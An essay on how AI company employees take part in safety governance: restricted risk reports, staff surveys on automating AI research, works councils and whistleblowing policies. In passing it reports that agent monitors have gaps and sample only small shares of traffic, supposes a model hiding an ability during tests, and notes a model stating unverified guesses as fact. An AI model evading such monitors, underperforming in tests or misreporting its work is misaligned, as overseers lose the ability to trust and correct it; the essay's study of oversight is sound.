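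The August report also includes details that are reasonable to keep from most readers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog rud.is, Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring of AI agents has gaps and can be disabled in simple ways. Only the unredacted version of Anthropic's report describes the specific weaknesses, and anyone who wanted to run an agent without supervision could use that description as instructions.

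Some people with inside access exploit weaknesses. The August report describes a small number of contractors who found a way to get a key to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, and could then hold unrestricted conversations with it. Since May 2025, Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models has not been designed to stop sophisticated insiders. These are people who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and limiting what they know is one of the few remaining defences against them.

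In the first version of the policy, Anthropic already planned to restrict knowledge of training techniques to those who needed it before it trained more dangerous models, to avoid spreading such models and empowering "bad actors". A risk report usually reveals less than the training code would, but competitors could still learn from a leaked one about a new model or how much computing a company devotes to research. Charnock and colleagues worry that public news of a big shift towards internal research could push rivals to speed up.

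They also warn that disclosures could help misaligned models evade safeguards. The risk seems to apply inside a company too, since an AI agent with access to an employee's files might be able to read a report on how to avoid the monitor.

Wide circulation may also make the reports less frank. Charnock and colleagues raise the possibility that pressure to publish would discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. Someone writing an internal report might likewise soften a passage about a colleague's mistake if they knew the whole company would read it. Anthropic's embarrassing public disclosures in August suggest that a wide readership doesn't always have this effect.

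### Choosing the readers

Anthropic's compromise is to let a limited group read everything. To see why this might work, suppose each reader independently has a 1% chance of spotting a particular error and a 0.05% chance of leaking the report (both figures are invented). With *n* readers, the chance that at least one spots the error is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the chance that at least one leaks the report is 1 − 0.9995ⁿ.

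With 20 readers, there is an 18% chance that someone finds the error and a 1% chance of a leak. With 200, the chances are 87% and about 10%. With 2,000, someone will almost certainly find the error, but the chance of a leak rises to 63%. Most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred readers, while the risk of a leak keeps growing.

But some readers are more likely than others to catch an error. Suppose that only four employees understand the system where the error lies, and each has a 25% chance of recognising it. Twenty readers including all four would have a 68% chance of catching the error, while 200 readers without them might have no chance. The choice of readers therefore matters a great deal, but the policy doesn't explain how Anthropic chooses its 200, and it would allow all of them to be senior managers.

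Readers with full access can also tell colleagues who see only a redacted version whether the missing text would change the conclusion, without revealing what it contains. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic gave all the text it had redacted to its Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees more broadly, and asked the team to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). It took the same approach in February 2026 with its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6.

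When Anthropic commissions a full external review, its current policy requires the reviewers to assess whether any redaction in the public report is material to their disagreements with the report. Nobody has to assess the redactions in the version that regular-clearance staff receive, although a few cleared employees from outside the drafting team could do so at little extra risk.

Even full access to a report is of limited use to readers who can't get answers to their questions. The independent evaluator METR drew on five passages missing from the public report, a draft internal review and replies to more than two dozen questions for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR (2026) then expected Anthropic to revise the public text along the lines the review anticipated. Anthropic expects to spend some time on outside reviewers' questions, but its policy makes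 no similar provision for the 200 employees.

### Two employees read the same decision

A hypothetical company decides to keep using a powerful internal model. In a summary for staff, it claims that automated monitoring covers the model's work, that filters screen all traffic for help with biological weapons, and that the overall risk is low. An engineer who runs the contractors' rating platform gets this summary, while a statistician on another team gets the full evidence, including the monitoring rates from Anthropic's August report, as quoted on rud.is.

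The statistician finds that "covers" overstates how much the monitor reads. It reads a quarter of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools and about 0.02% of everything else. If the model did something harmful 1,000 times in that last category, a monitor that recognised every case it read would have only about an 18% chance of catching any of them. At the 0.2% rate, the chance would be about 86%. The statistician can now ask whether "low" is justified for rare or brief misbehaviour.

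The engineer can't do any of this, but she notices the word "all". Requests from her platform carry an internal-use label, and she knows that traffic with this label skips the filters. In the real case, thezvi attributes the gap to such a label. The statistician has good test results for the filters and no reason to suspect that some traffic never reaches them.

| Error | Engineer with the summary | Statistician with the evidence |
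|---|---|---|
| Contractors' traffic skips the filters | Finds it from her own work | Misses it unless somebody recorded it |
| The monitor reads too little to catch rare acts | Misses it | Finds it from the monitoring rates |
| The summary drops an important caveat | Misses it | Finds it by comparing the two documents |
| The model hides an ability during tests | Might notice it in daily use | Might find signs of it in the test records |

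The engineer's discovery depends on the company's summary being specific. If the company had claimed only to have "strong protections against biological misuse", she would have had nothing to contradict. Specific claims, such as which traffic the filters screen and how much the monitor reads, give employees without access to the evidence a chance to find mistakes that people who have it missed.

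## How employees contribute to risk assessments and safety rules

The engineer and the statistician were checking a decision their company had already made. Employees can have more influence earlier, while the company is still gathering evidence or writing its rules. Their influence depends on whether management only asks what they know, lets them design part of the system, or is legally required to hear their views.

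### Asking staff whether a model could replace them

In May 2025 Anthropic began surveying its own researchers about how close its models were to automating AI research. A model that could do this might help build a better successor, which would speed up research further. Anthropic thought that asking researchers might be cheaper and more informative than building a representative set of test tasks.

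Four members of Anthropic's technical staff each spent over two hours trying Claude Opus 4 on their own research. They took notes, estimated how much it raised their productivity, and judged whether it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. All four said it could not. Anthropic would treat the survey as evidence against this capability if fewer than half said yes and their median estimated productivity boost was below 3×.

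Anthropic repeated the survey for later models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports answers from seven people, and the next three surveys had 16 to 18 respondents each.

| Model | Date | Staff surveyed | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 4 | Nobody thought so |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 7 | Nobody thought so |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 18 | Nobody thought so, but two called it a near-complete replacement |
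| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | After follow-up, 15 thought it unlikely within three months and one gave no direct answer |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 18 | One thought it already could, and four saw a 50% chance within three months |

In 2025 staff judged whether the model could do the job as it stood. In 2026 they also judged whether it could become a "drop-in" replacement within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

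Four people are too few to rule out much. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random, there would be a 5% chance of all four saying no if 53% of its researchers thought the answer was yes. With 18 noes, that 53% falls to 15%. A bigger survey was feasible, at least for shorter questions, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a March 2026 poll of 130 employees.

The 2025 threshold was also lax. Eight of the 18 people who assessed Opus 4.5 could have said yes without breaching the limit on yes answers. Anthropic reported a median productivity improvement of 100%, or 2×, which was well below the limit. The mean was 220%, or 3.2×, so a few people must have reported much larger gains. Anthropic had recruited most of this group from the 30 heaviest internal users of Claude Code, its coding tool. Heavy users' skill helps in assessing the most a model can do, but they may also be unusually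 enthusiastic about it. Respondents may also struggle to separate a model's effect from that of its tools. In the Sonnet 4.5 survey, four of the seven respondents attributed most of their productivity gain to Claude Code.

Respondents also have personal reasons to prefer one answer. Answering yes could lead to a delay that costs them money, and it means admitting that a machine could do a colleague's job. Someone who wants AI to slow down might be more inclined to say yes. Nobody can tell from a tally of the answers how much either motive affected them.

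### The survey that carried the most weight

These weaknesses became serious with Opus 4.6. Because recent models had passed most of the automated tests, Anthropic based its judgment about automated research mainly on the 16 survey responses. METR reviewed the reasoning and concluded that the survey could not show that the danger was very unlikely.

The lowest answer staff could choose for the three-month question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 could have put the chance at 45%, and the result would still have looked reassuring. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage. It also objected to the framing, because staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs on "ruling out" the danger, and the table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

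Five people at first chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been forecasting a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But if a company questions only the people who gave the alarming answer, the result can only become more reassuring. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, but nobody asked them. The follow-up also showed that the people running the survey knew who had given which answer, which may make staff more careful next time.

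Anthropic then wrote that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold. METR called this inaccurate because one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it expected a correction.

METR also doubts that people can judge AI's effect on their own work. In a randomised trial it published in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people haven't necessarily become better at estimating the tools' effect.

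METR eventually agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. An outsider could therefore reach this conclusion with hardly any help from the survey.

### From opinions to records of work

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic did not follow up on the alarming answers, though it suspected that a clarifying conversation would have lowered them. In response to a separate question, employees reported an average productivity boost of around 4×. In 2025 Anthropic had wanted a median below 3×. It now argued that faster individual work does not speed up research to the same degree, partly because testing good ideas still requires computing power, and estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled. The argument is plausible,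 but it also shows that a numerical threshold does little to constrain a company that can decide afterwards how to interpret the result.

The survey no longer decided the matter. The main reason Anthropic gave was a qualitative judgment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgment was hard to make clear to others. It had also followed up several early claims by staff that the model had made a major research contribution, and found that each contribution was smaller than it first seemed, or different. It acknowledged that checking only the positive claims introduced some bias.

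In June 2026 Anthropic reported on 886 instances of day-to-day use of Mythos 5 instead of a replacement survey. It had used Claude to search them for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41 of them, about 5%, Mythos 5 had stated an unverified guess as fact. It told one employee that a software release was healthy after checking for only one type of error.

Records like these are better evidence than opinions because a colleague can check them. But Anthropic gave no comparable error rate for people, and junior researchers also state guesses as facts. Outsiders can check even less of the evidence for Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic described the model's failings without quoting examples. Anthropic did report results from CoBench, an internal test in which a model gets an old snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and has to diagnose a problem that engineers later solved.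 Staff contribute to this test through work they have already done, so their enthusiasm for the model matters much less.

In its 2025 risk management framework, xAI proposed a different kind of survey, asking employees to forecast AI progress, including future capabilities and benchmark results. Such forecasts are useful because the company can later check them against what happened and learn whose judgment to trust. But the plan set no threshold for the answers, so a worrying forecast would not oblige xAI to act.

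### Eight developers and 14 legal requirements

Respondents have no say in what the company does with their answers. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) tested a fuller kind of participation at a start-up that makes AI software to train and support industrial workers. The company had about ten people in development and related roles. Its products did not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case the stricter rules later applied.

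Simon Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer and the study's first author. He extracted 14 requirements from the Act, on subjects such as logging, documentation and human oversight, and adapted them with the chief technology officer. He left out those that mainly concerned company leadership or outside verification. The developers could therefore shape how the company met its obligations, but not who would make or check the decisions.

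Three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner took part in a workshop in November 2025. It lasted 90 minutes, the most time management thought it could spare, and took place during an already scheduled planning meeting. In three groups, they wrote down what the company already did about each requirement, what the product needed, and what they might do next. Then they agreed where to place each proposal on a chart of impact against effort.

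They came up with proposals for all 14 requirements. The researchers refined these and worked with the chief technology officer to turn them into a 12-month plan, with tasks in the company's ordinary project software. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed three of the tasks for eight weeks:

- Two developers installed a logging system in about 32 working hours. Engineers could now trace faults that customers had described poorly.
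- A two-hour check found that the company's chatbot already made it clear to users that they were dealing with AI. The company recorded this and changed nothing.
- Jarvers interviewed three developers and drew diagrams of the software with them, which took about eight hours. The developers thought the diagrams had negligible value beyond compliance.

About three-quarters of these 42 hours went into installing a logging system that the developers had already planned to use for finding bugs. In the workshop, they noticed that it would also help to meet a legal requirement. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the company would have done without the workshop. When the installation hit a technical problem on the first day, the chief technology officer allowed only one more day, because a longer delay might have made the company miss a customer deadline.

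The most troubling result for AI safety is that the developers placed formal risk management, along with technical documentation and data governance, in the corner of the chart labelled "Money Pit", for high-effort, low-impact work. They already looked for risks while debugging and reviewing code, and thought an auditable process would mainly serve auditors. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that outsiders need auditable evidence to check a self-interested company. If developers at a frontier AI company were free to set the priorities, they might likewise improve the tools they use every day and neglect the records that a board or regulator needs to challenge them.

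Some participants had a better opinion of governance afterwards, and one now saw it as "less like a necessary evil". Seven of the eight still agreed that it competed with product improvements for time and money. Four wanted developers to decide on and implement new requirements together with the governance officer, while two wanted to help only with implementation. Eight weeks is too short to know whether this enthusiasm lasted.

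The questionnaires before and after the workshop both asked for respondents' names, and participants filled in the second one before leaving. Sharing answers with the researchers was voluntary. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos promised not to pass individual responses to the employer and used pseudonyms, but they acknowledged that full anonymity was impossible in such a small group. The promise was also weakened by Jarvers's role as the company's own governance officer. Developers may have been reluctant to tell him that his workshop wasn't useful. An outside co-facilitator kept separate notes, and Papakyriakopoulos, who had no tie to the company, challenged Jarvers's interpretations each week. These precautions guard against bias in interpreting the answers more than against participants giving polite ones.

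### Rights that management cannot withdraw

The start-up's developers took part because management invited them. In Germany, the Works Constitution Act gives employees a right to take part in some decisions. Staff at a workplace with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council to represent everyone except senior executives. Staff have to start the process themselves, and most German workplaces have no council.

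An employer must give the council the information it needs for its duties and show it documents on request. The employer must also discuss plans to use AI in working procedures early enough for the council's objections to affect the plans. Since 2021 the law has presumed that a council needs an expert when it has to assess AI, although the council and employer still have to agree on the details. Companies with more than 100 permanent employees also report on matters such as finances and investment to an economic committee appointed by the council. They can withhold information if disclosing it would endanger trade secrets, and this exception might cover much of a risk report.

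On a few subjects, the council can block a decision. An employer needs its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and to set many of the rules on preventing accidents at work. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision.

These powers can affect AI safety incidentally. The start-up's new logging system recorded which customer organisation was using the AI, but not which person had verified a result, although the AI Act requires that record for certain high-risk systems. If a German employer used such a system itself and began to record names, the log would become a way to monitor staff, and a works council could demand a say. But the council would have no power over whether the employer released a dangerous model to the public. Monitoring was also the deciding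 issue in a January 2024 ruling by a labour court in Hamburg. The court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the company could not see into those accounts and so could not use them for monitoring.

Workers and managers can address workplace dangers together through joint health and safety committees. Ontario requires one in most workplaces with 20 or more workers, and at least half the members must be workers without managerial duties. The committee can inspect the workplace, obtain information about hazards and recommend changes. The employer must answer written recommendations within 21 days and give reasons for any it rejects. A trained worker member and a trained management member must normally agree before they can stop dangerous work. In Sweden, if the employer does not deal with an immediate and serious danger to workers, their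 safety representative can halt the work alone until a public authority decides.

### Do these rights change anything?

The evidence is mixed, and none of it concerns AI. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave employees of firms with at least 150 staff a right to representation on boards or advisory councils, comparing these firms with smaller ones before and after the change. Productivity and firm survival rose slightly, job quality improved a little at most, and employees were no less likely to quit. Interviews suggested that the new bodies improved the flow of information but gave workers little extra power. For AI safety, better information would help, but it would not stop an executive who had the information and wanted to go ahead.

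Studies of German works councils are harder to interpret because employees choose whether to elect one and may do so when their firm is already in trouble. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer concluded in their review *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) that worker representation on boards and in the workplace mostly had no effect or a small positive effect on firms and employees.

The figures for safety committees are more impressive. In *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (1995), Reilly, Paci and Holl found that British manufacturing plants with a joint committee whose worker members were all chosen by unions had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than plants where management decided alone. But managers who already cared about safety may have been more willing to accept a committee. Research in Ontario by Lewchuk, Robb and Walters (1996) suggests that this willingness matters,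 because joint committees did more to reduce injuries that kept people off work where managers and workers had some sympathy for running safety together than where the law had forced a committee on them.

Injuries are also frequent enough for a committee to learn from them. A factory can see within a year or two whether a new machine guard has helped, but an AI company may get no warning before a catastrophe.

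Legislators wrote all these rights to protect people at work, but a released model that helps someone build a weapon mostly harms people outside the company, who can't vote for its works council. Elected representatives may know little about model testing, and the law gives them no general right to see a risk report. American companies can't simply copy the German system, because US labour law forbids an employer to set up or dominate a staff body that deals with it over working conditions.

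### Consultation, advice and veto

Companies can describe consultations, advisory bodies and vetoes all as "involving staff", but these give employees very different amounts of power. In a consultation, the decision-maker asks for views and is then free to ignore them. An advisory body makes a recommendation that the decision-maker is supposed to consider and sometimes has to answer. A veto lets its holder block the decision, at least for a time.

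| Arrangement | Who takes part | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff surveys and comments on risk reports | Employees the company asks | Consultation |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Leaders whom management appoints | Advice, which the chief executive can reject or do without |
| Joint committee in Ontario | Managers and workers | Advice, with a written answer within 21 days |
| German works council on monitoring technology | Elected employees | Veto, unless a conciliation board overrides it |
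| Swedish safety representative facing serious danger | One workers' representative | Temporary veto |

Safety frameworks often leave these differences unclear. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for risk governance was 20%, but a company that combined its competitors' best practices would have scored 75%. The scores were based on what companies had written down, so some frameworks may work better in practice than their scores suggest. Several companies have since revised their frameworks.

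The easiest improvement would be to require a reply to staff comments. Anthropic already passes these comments to its board, and could adopt something like Ontario's 21-day deadline for replies without giving up control of any decision. An employee would then learn whether anyone had understood her objection, and a weak answer would give her something specific to challenge.

A permanent staff veto over releases is harder to justify. Employees are no more accountable to the public than executives are, and a small group could threaten a veto to win an unrelated dispute. A temporary veto would be less risky. For example, five employees with access to the full evidence might be able to delay a release for ten working days by filing a written objection. When a safety representative in Sweden stops dangerous work, a public authority decides whether it can resume. An AI company would need someone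 other than the executive who wanted the release to make that decision.

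## Internal channels for raising safety concerns

An employee whose comment on a risk report goes unanswered can raise the matter through a speak-up channel. The company's response then depends heavily on how it classifies her concern. Companies know how to investigate a broken rule, but they are much less sure how to handle a warning that a permitted decision is dangerous.

The Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI (2026) revised on 12 January, contains the most detailed public rules. Anthropic has published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy but keeps its general whistleblowing policy private. Google and Meta outline their channels in public codes of conduct, and xAI has no public policy.

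### What counts as a safety concern

OpenAI separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes fraud, harassment, leaks, breaking the law and "intentional violations" of the company's AI safety policies. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, such as weak protection against a known risk or a danger from a new ability. An employee who thinks a safety rule is too lax can therefore use the channel even if nobody has broken it.

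OpenAI's distinction between safety concerns and misconduct can be hard to apply. It lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but treats an intentional violation of a safety policy as misconduct. If a team skips a required test without breaking the law, the classification depends on whether it did so on purpose, and often only an investigation could establish that. This matters because OpenAI investigates misconduct but describes its review of a safety concern as "not considered a formal investigation".

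Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of the scaling policy. As AIWI pointed out when the first version appeared, other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic has not released. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic said that a February 2026 update added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach before they accuse anyone.

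The channel depends on the scaling policy, so its scope changes whenever Anthropic edits that policy. For example, when Anthropic dropped its requirement for separate internal reviewers in July 2026, employees probably could no longer report the lack of such reviewers as a breach.

Google has told the Future of Life Institute that its internal policies cover breaches of its safety framework, pressure to compromise safety standards, and credible safety concerns even when no specific rule has been broken. They also cover misleading statements about AI to regulators, evaluators or the public. Anthropic and Meta gave equally broad answers in 2026, although Meta was still developing its procedure for reporting breaches of its AI framework. OpenAI did not claim to cover misleading statements. xAI, which last answered in 2025, listed only violations of the law. An xAI engineer who thinks a lawful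 release is reckless may therefore have no protected way to object.

### From report to outcome

| Stage | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: breach of the scaling policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, Security or an anonymous line | Ordinary discussion, Compliance or the anonymous line | Several channels, including an anonymous one |
| Acknowledgement | Within two business days, as an aim | No deadline | No known deadline |
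| Who handles it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance, with subject experts | Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Question to settle | Did somebody break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide with enough information? | Did Anthropic break the scaling policy? |
| Feedback | Update within 30 days | Notice that the review has ended | No known deadline |
| Appeal | None described | None described | None known |

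OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings first, because judging them takes a lot of context. This is sensible advice for most doubts, but employees who are uncomfortable doing so can go straight to Compliance or the Integrity Line, an anonymous, round-the-clock line that OpenAI introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says it can't see metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and it can send the reporter questions through the line without learning their name. Anthropic's anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside service. Neither system can do much to protect a reporter's anonymity if only a few people knew about the problem, because the content of the report will narrow down who sent it.

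OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct report to an investigator. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether somebody broke a rule. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, and agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The policy doesn't define who counts as appropriate, and a manager whose own deadline caused the problem would be a poor choice.

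Compliance works with subject experts on safety concerns. It may conclude that the right people have already made the decision or are making it, or it may send the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The aim is to determine whether the right decision-makers had enough information. This process is a good way to catch a test result that never reached them. It is much less useful to an employee who believes the decision-makers read the result and took an unreasonable risk, because Compliance can close her case without considering whether she is right.

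OpenAI sets deadlines, but none of them appears in the part of its policy on safety concerns. The company promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended, and more generally to communicate outcomes "to the extent appropriate", but it does not promise to give reasons. A model could be released before an employee learns whether anyone has looked at her report, although California law requires monthly updates on some reports of this kind.

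OpenAI's policy describes neither an appeal, which would let people who raise concerns challenge a bad answer, nor a right to escalate, which would let them take their reports to the board themselves. Google told the Institute in 2025 that people who raise concerns there could go higher up, or to a regulator, if Google missed its deadlines. This wouldn't help someone who got a prompt but mistaken answer.

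Companies have disclosed even less about their records of safety concerns. A good record would contain the original report, the evidence, the decision and the reasons for it, and the company would keep it long enough to spot patterns. Suppose three employees report over two years that the same team rushes its tests. Each report might look like a minor quarrel on its own, but an investigator who could see all three would have grounds to examine the team.

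### When the concern is about senior leaders

OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision on safety, so a serious objection to a release will often be an objection to his decision. The company's published policy has no separate route for reports about him. Under the policy, the Audit Committee "may" hear about serious misconduct, and Compliance decides whether a safety concern reaches the board's safety committee. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found it unclear how independent Compliance is from executives, and listed the lack of a separate route among the gaps between the policy and California's requirements.

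The Future of Life Institute nonetheless gave OpenAI full marks for having a channel for complaints about executives, after OpenAI told it that staff can report to a board member or board committee. Both assessments could be accurate if that route exists, but the board is not on the list of recipients in the policy that employees read. An engineer who wanted to report the chief executive would have to work out whom to contact.

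At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports of noncompliance and also decides, with the chief executive, whether to approve each risk report. An employee who thinks an approval breached the policy may be reporting to one of the two people who gave it. Anthropic's October 2024 scaling policy partly addressed this by requiring a way to pass reports about the officer's conduct to the board. The Institute's score for a separate executive channel at Anthropic fell from 7 out of 10 in 2025 to 0 in 2026, so staff should check what the current policy provides before they name the officer in a report.

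Meta planned to send every report under its new AI procedure to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. A complaint that the Chief AI Officer had pushed through an unsafe model would therefore go to that same officer. xAI's 2025 list of recipients was managers, HR, the legal department and the authorities, with no board member. Google's included a board member or committee, a dedicated ethics officer and an outside third party. On paper, this is the best of the three arrangements for complaints about leaders, but Google hasn't published the policies behind its answer.

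### A missed safety test under two policies

Suppose a company's rules require a cybersecurity test on the final version of a model. The team tests an earlier version, retrains the model and runs out of time to repeat the test. The release summary describes cybersecurity testing as complete. An engineer notices that the test predates the retraining, raises this in a launch meeting and hears that the earlier result is close enough. On Monday 1 June she files a report.

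At OpenAI, the process depends on how Compliance classifies her report. If Compliance treats the missed test as misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report by Wednesday and should update her by 1 July. An investigator can read the team's messages and find out who decided to skip the test. If Compliance treats it as a safety concern, it asks experts whether the decision-makers knew that nobody had tested the final version. If the summary misled them, Compliance has a strong reason to escalate. If they knew and accepted the earlier result, Compliance can close the case, possibly after the model is on sale.

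The engineer can improve her chances by writing a report that fits either heading. It should name the rule, give the dates of the test and the retraining, and point out the misleading summary. She doesn't need to guess at anyone's motives, because OpenAI protects a reporter who reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention.

At Anthropic, she could start by asking informally whether the missed test breaches the scaling policy. It might not, because the current policy relies on the overall argument in a risk report, and a report that openly used results from a similar model might comply. But if the report claimed that the final model had passed the test, she would have a good case that it was inaccurate. Her formal report would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who may have approved the document she is criticising.

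Anthropic's investigators may well understand the test better than OpenAI's. The Institute gave Anthropic 10 for its investigators' independence, expertise and resources, and OpenAI 5. But if Anthropic's investigators found no breach, the engineer would have to start again under the unpublished general policy. OpenAI's channel would at least accept her doubt about the test even if no one had broken a rule. At either company, the missed test would be urgent if the model was about to be released, and neither published procedure would pause the release while someone investigated.

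### The 29-item scoring

The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items in July 2026. It took most of the items from ISO 37002 (an international standard for whistleblowing systems), International Chamber of Commerce guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added some on AI safety. It rated each item from 0 to 10 using public documents and companies' survey answers, and gave 0 where it had no information.

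| Category (number of items) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage (8) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation (7) | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation (5) | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight and quality control (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions (4) | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| **Average, July 2026** | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
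| **Average, 2025** | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Alibaba Cloud and Mistral averaged 0.5 in 2026, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0 throughout.

All nine companies scored 0 on five items:

- measuring whether the system works, for example by tracking outcomes, retaliation and reporters' satisfaction
- rules on how long to keep reports and when to delete them
- a secure system for documenting cases
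- regular audit and certification by an outside body
- monitoring for retaliation for at least 12 months after an investigation

A 0 can mean that the Institute found no information, so some companies may do these things privately. A company can also score 0 despite a partial effort. For example, OpenAI may contact people 30 to 45 days after closing certain types of case, including retaliation, to ask how they are being treated, though this is well short of 12 months.

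The averages are too close together to rank the leading companies. Each category counts equally, so each of the four AI safety items has twice the weight of each of the eight items on channels. There also seem to be mistakes in the arithmetic. Google scored 10 on all four AI safety items, yet its average for the category is listed as 9, the same as in 2025. With a 10, its overall average would be 5.8, ahead of Anthropic's. xAI's item scores give an overall average of 1.2, but the listed figure is 1.0.

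A deeper problem is that a survey answer can earn as many points as a published rule. Google scored higher than OpenAI without publishing a full policy. Researchers can read OpenAI's policy and see that it lacks deadlines for safety concerns, but they can't examine Google's internal policies in the same way.

### Did the policies change, or the scoring?

Some scores rose because companies improved their policies. OpenAI went from 0 to 10 on both acknowledgement and feedback after adding its deadlines, although these apply only to misconduct. Anthropic rose from 0 to 10 on making its policy accessible after it published one. Meta also improved a lot, but it answered the survey in 2026 and not in 2025, so the Institute may have learned about protections that Meta already had.

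Other changes must have come from the scoring. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI, Google and Meta 10 each for anonymous reporting with two-way communication in 2025, but 0 each in 2026. Yet OpenAI's current policy describes an anonymous reporting line through which the company can reply. Restoring those ten points would raise OpenAI's average from 5.4 to 5.6.

Google reported no changes to its policy since the previous year, but its scores changed on 11 of the 29 items. For example, its score for protecting people who handle reports rose from 0 to 8. The Institute assessed xAI in both years on the same 2025 survey answers, but six of xAI's scores changed.

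The Institute's scores for Google's deadlines are also hard to explain. In 2025 Google said it acknowledges reports within seven days, provides updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, but the Institute gave it 0 for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback in both years. The Institute may reasonably have doubted a promise it could not check, yet it gave Google full marks for protecting disclosures to the media, apparently also on the basis of a survey answer.

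A few of the drops in score are defensible. OpenAI fell from 10 to 5 on protection for staff who go public, and its policy mentions such protection only in the European Union appendix. Its drop from 10 to 0 on reports to outside AI safety bodies looks harsh, since staff may report to any government body with legal authority to receive the information, though the policy doesn't name a dedicated AI safety institute.

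The scoring criteria are a useful checklist of what a good policy contains, and the items on which every company scored 0 deserve attention. A year-on-year change in a company's average score is weak evidence that its employees have become safer or less safe.

### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's revision

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reviewed OpenAI's original three-page policy with outside specialists and sent the company 13 recommendations. It judged that the 13-page revision significantly or partially addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving this advice, so the changes cannot all be attributed to AIWI's recommendations.

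AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance because the Legal team, which had dominated the old system, has a duty to protect the company. It also praised the separate category for AI safety concerns and the new deadlines, but did not mention that the deadlines do not cover that category. In January 2026 it considered the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's.

Its remaining criticisms included that there were no appeals, no direct route to the board's safety committee and no published measure of performance. Outside the EU appendix, OpenAI also doesn't explain when it needs a reporter's consent to share information that could identify them. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may follow better practices than it has written down. But employees have to act on what they know, and AIWI thinks well-informed staff may avoid the channel, particularly for the reports a board most needs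 to receive, those about senior leaders or catastrophic risks.

AIWI's founder had become much more critical by October. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two co-authors argued that OpenAI was policing its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. OpenAI had just dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to the board's safety committee for clear procedures.

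### The case for publishing policies and results

AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call also known as the "Publish Your Policies" campaign, sets out three levels of openness. At Level 0, a company discloses that it has a policy and may give a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the full policy, including who investigates and how long they have. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and what people who raised concerns thought of the process. AIWI credits only OpenAI with reaching Level 1, and no AI company with reaching Level 2.

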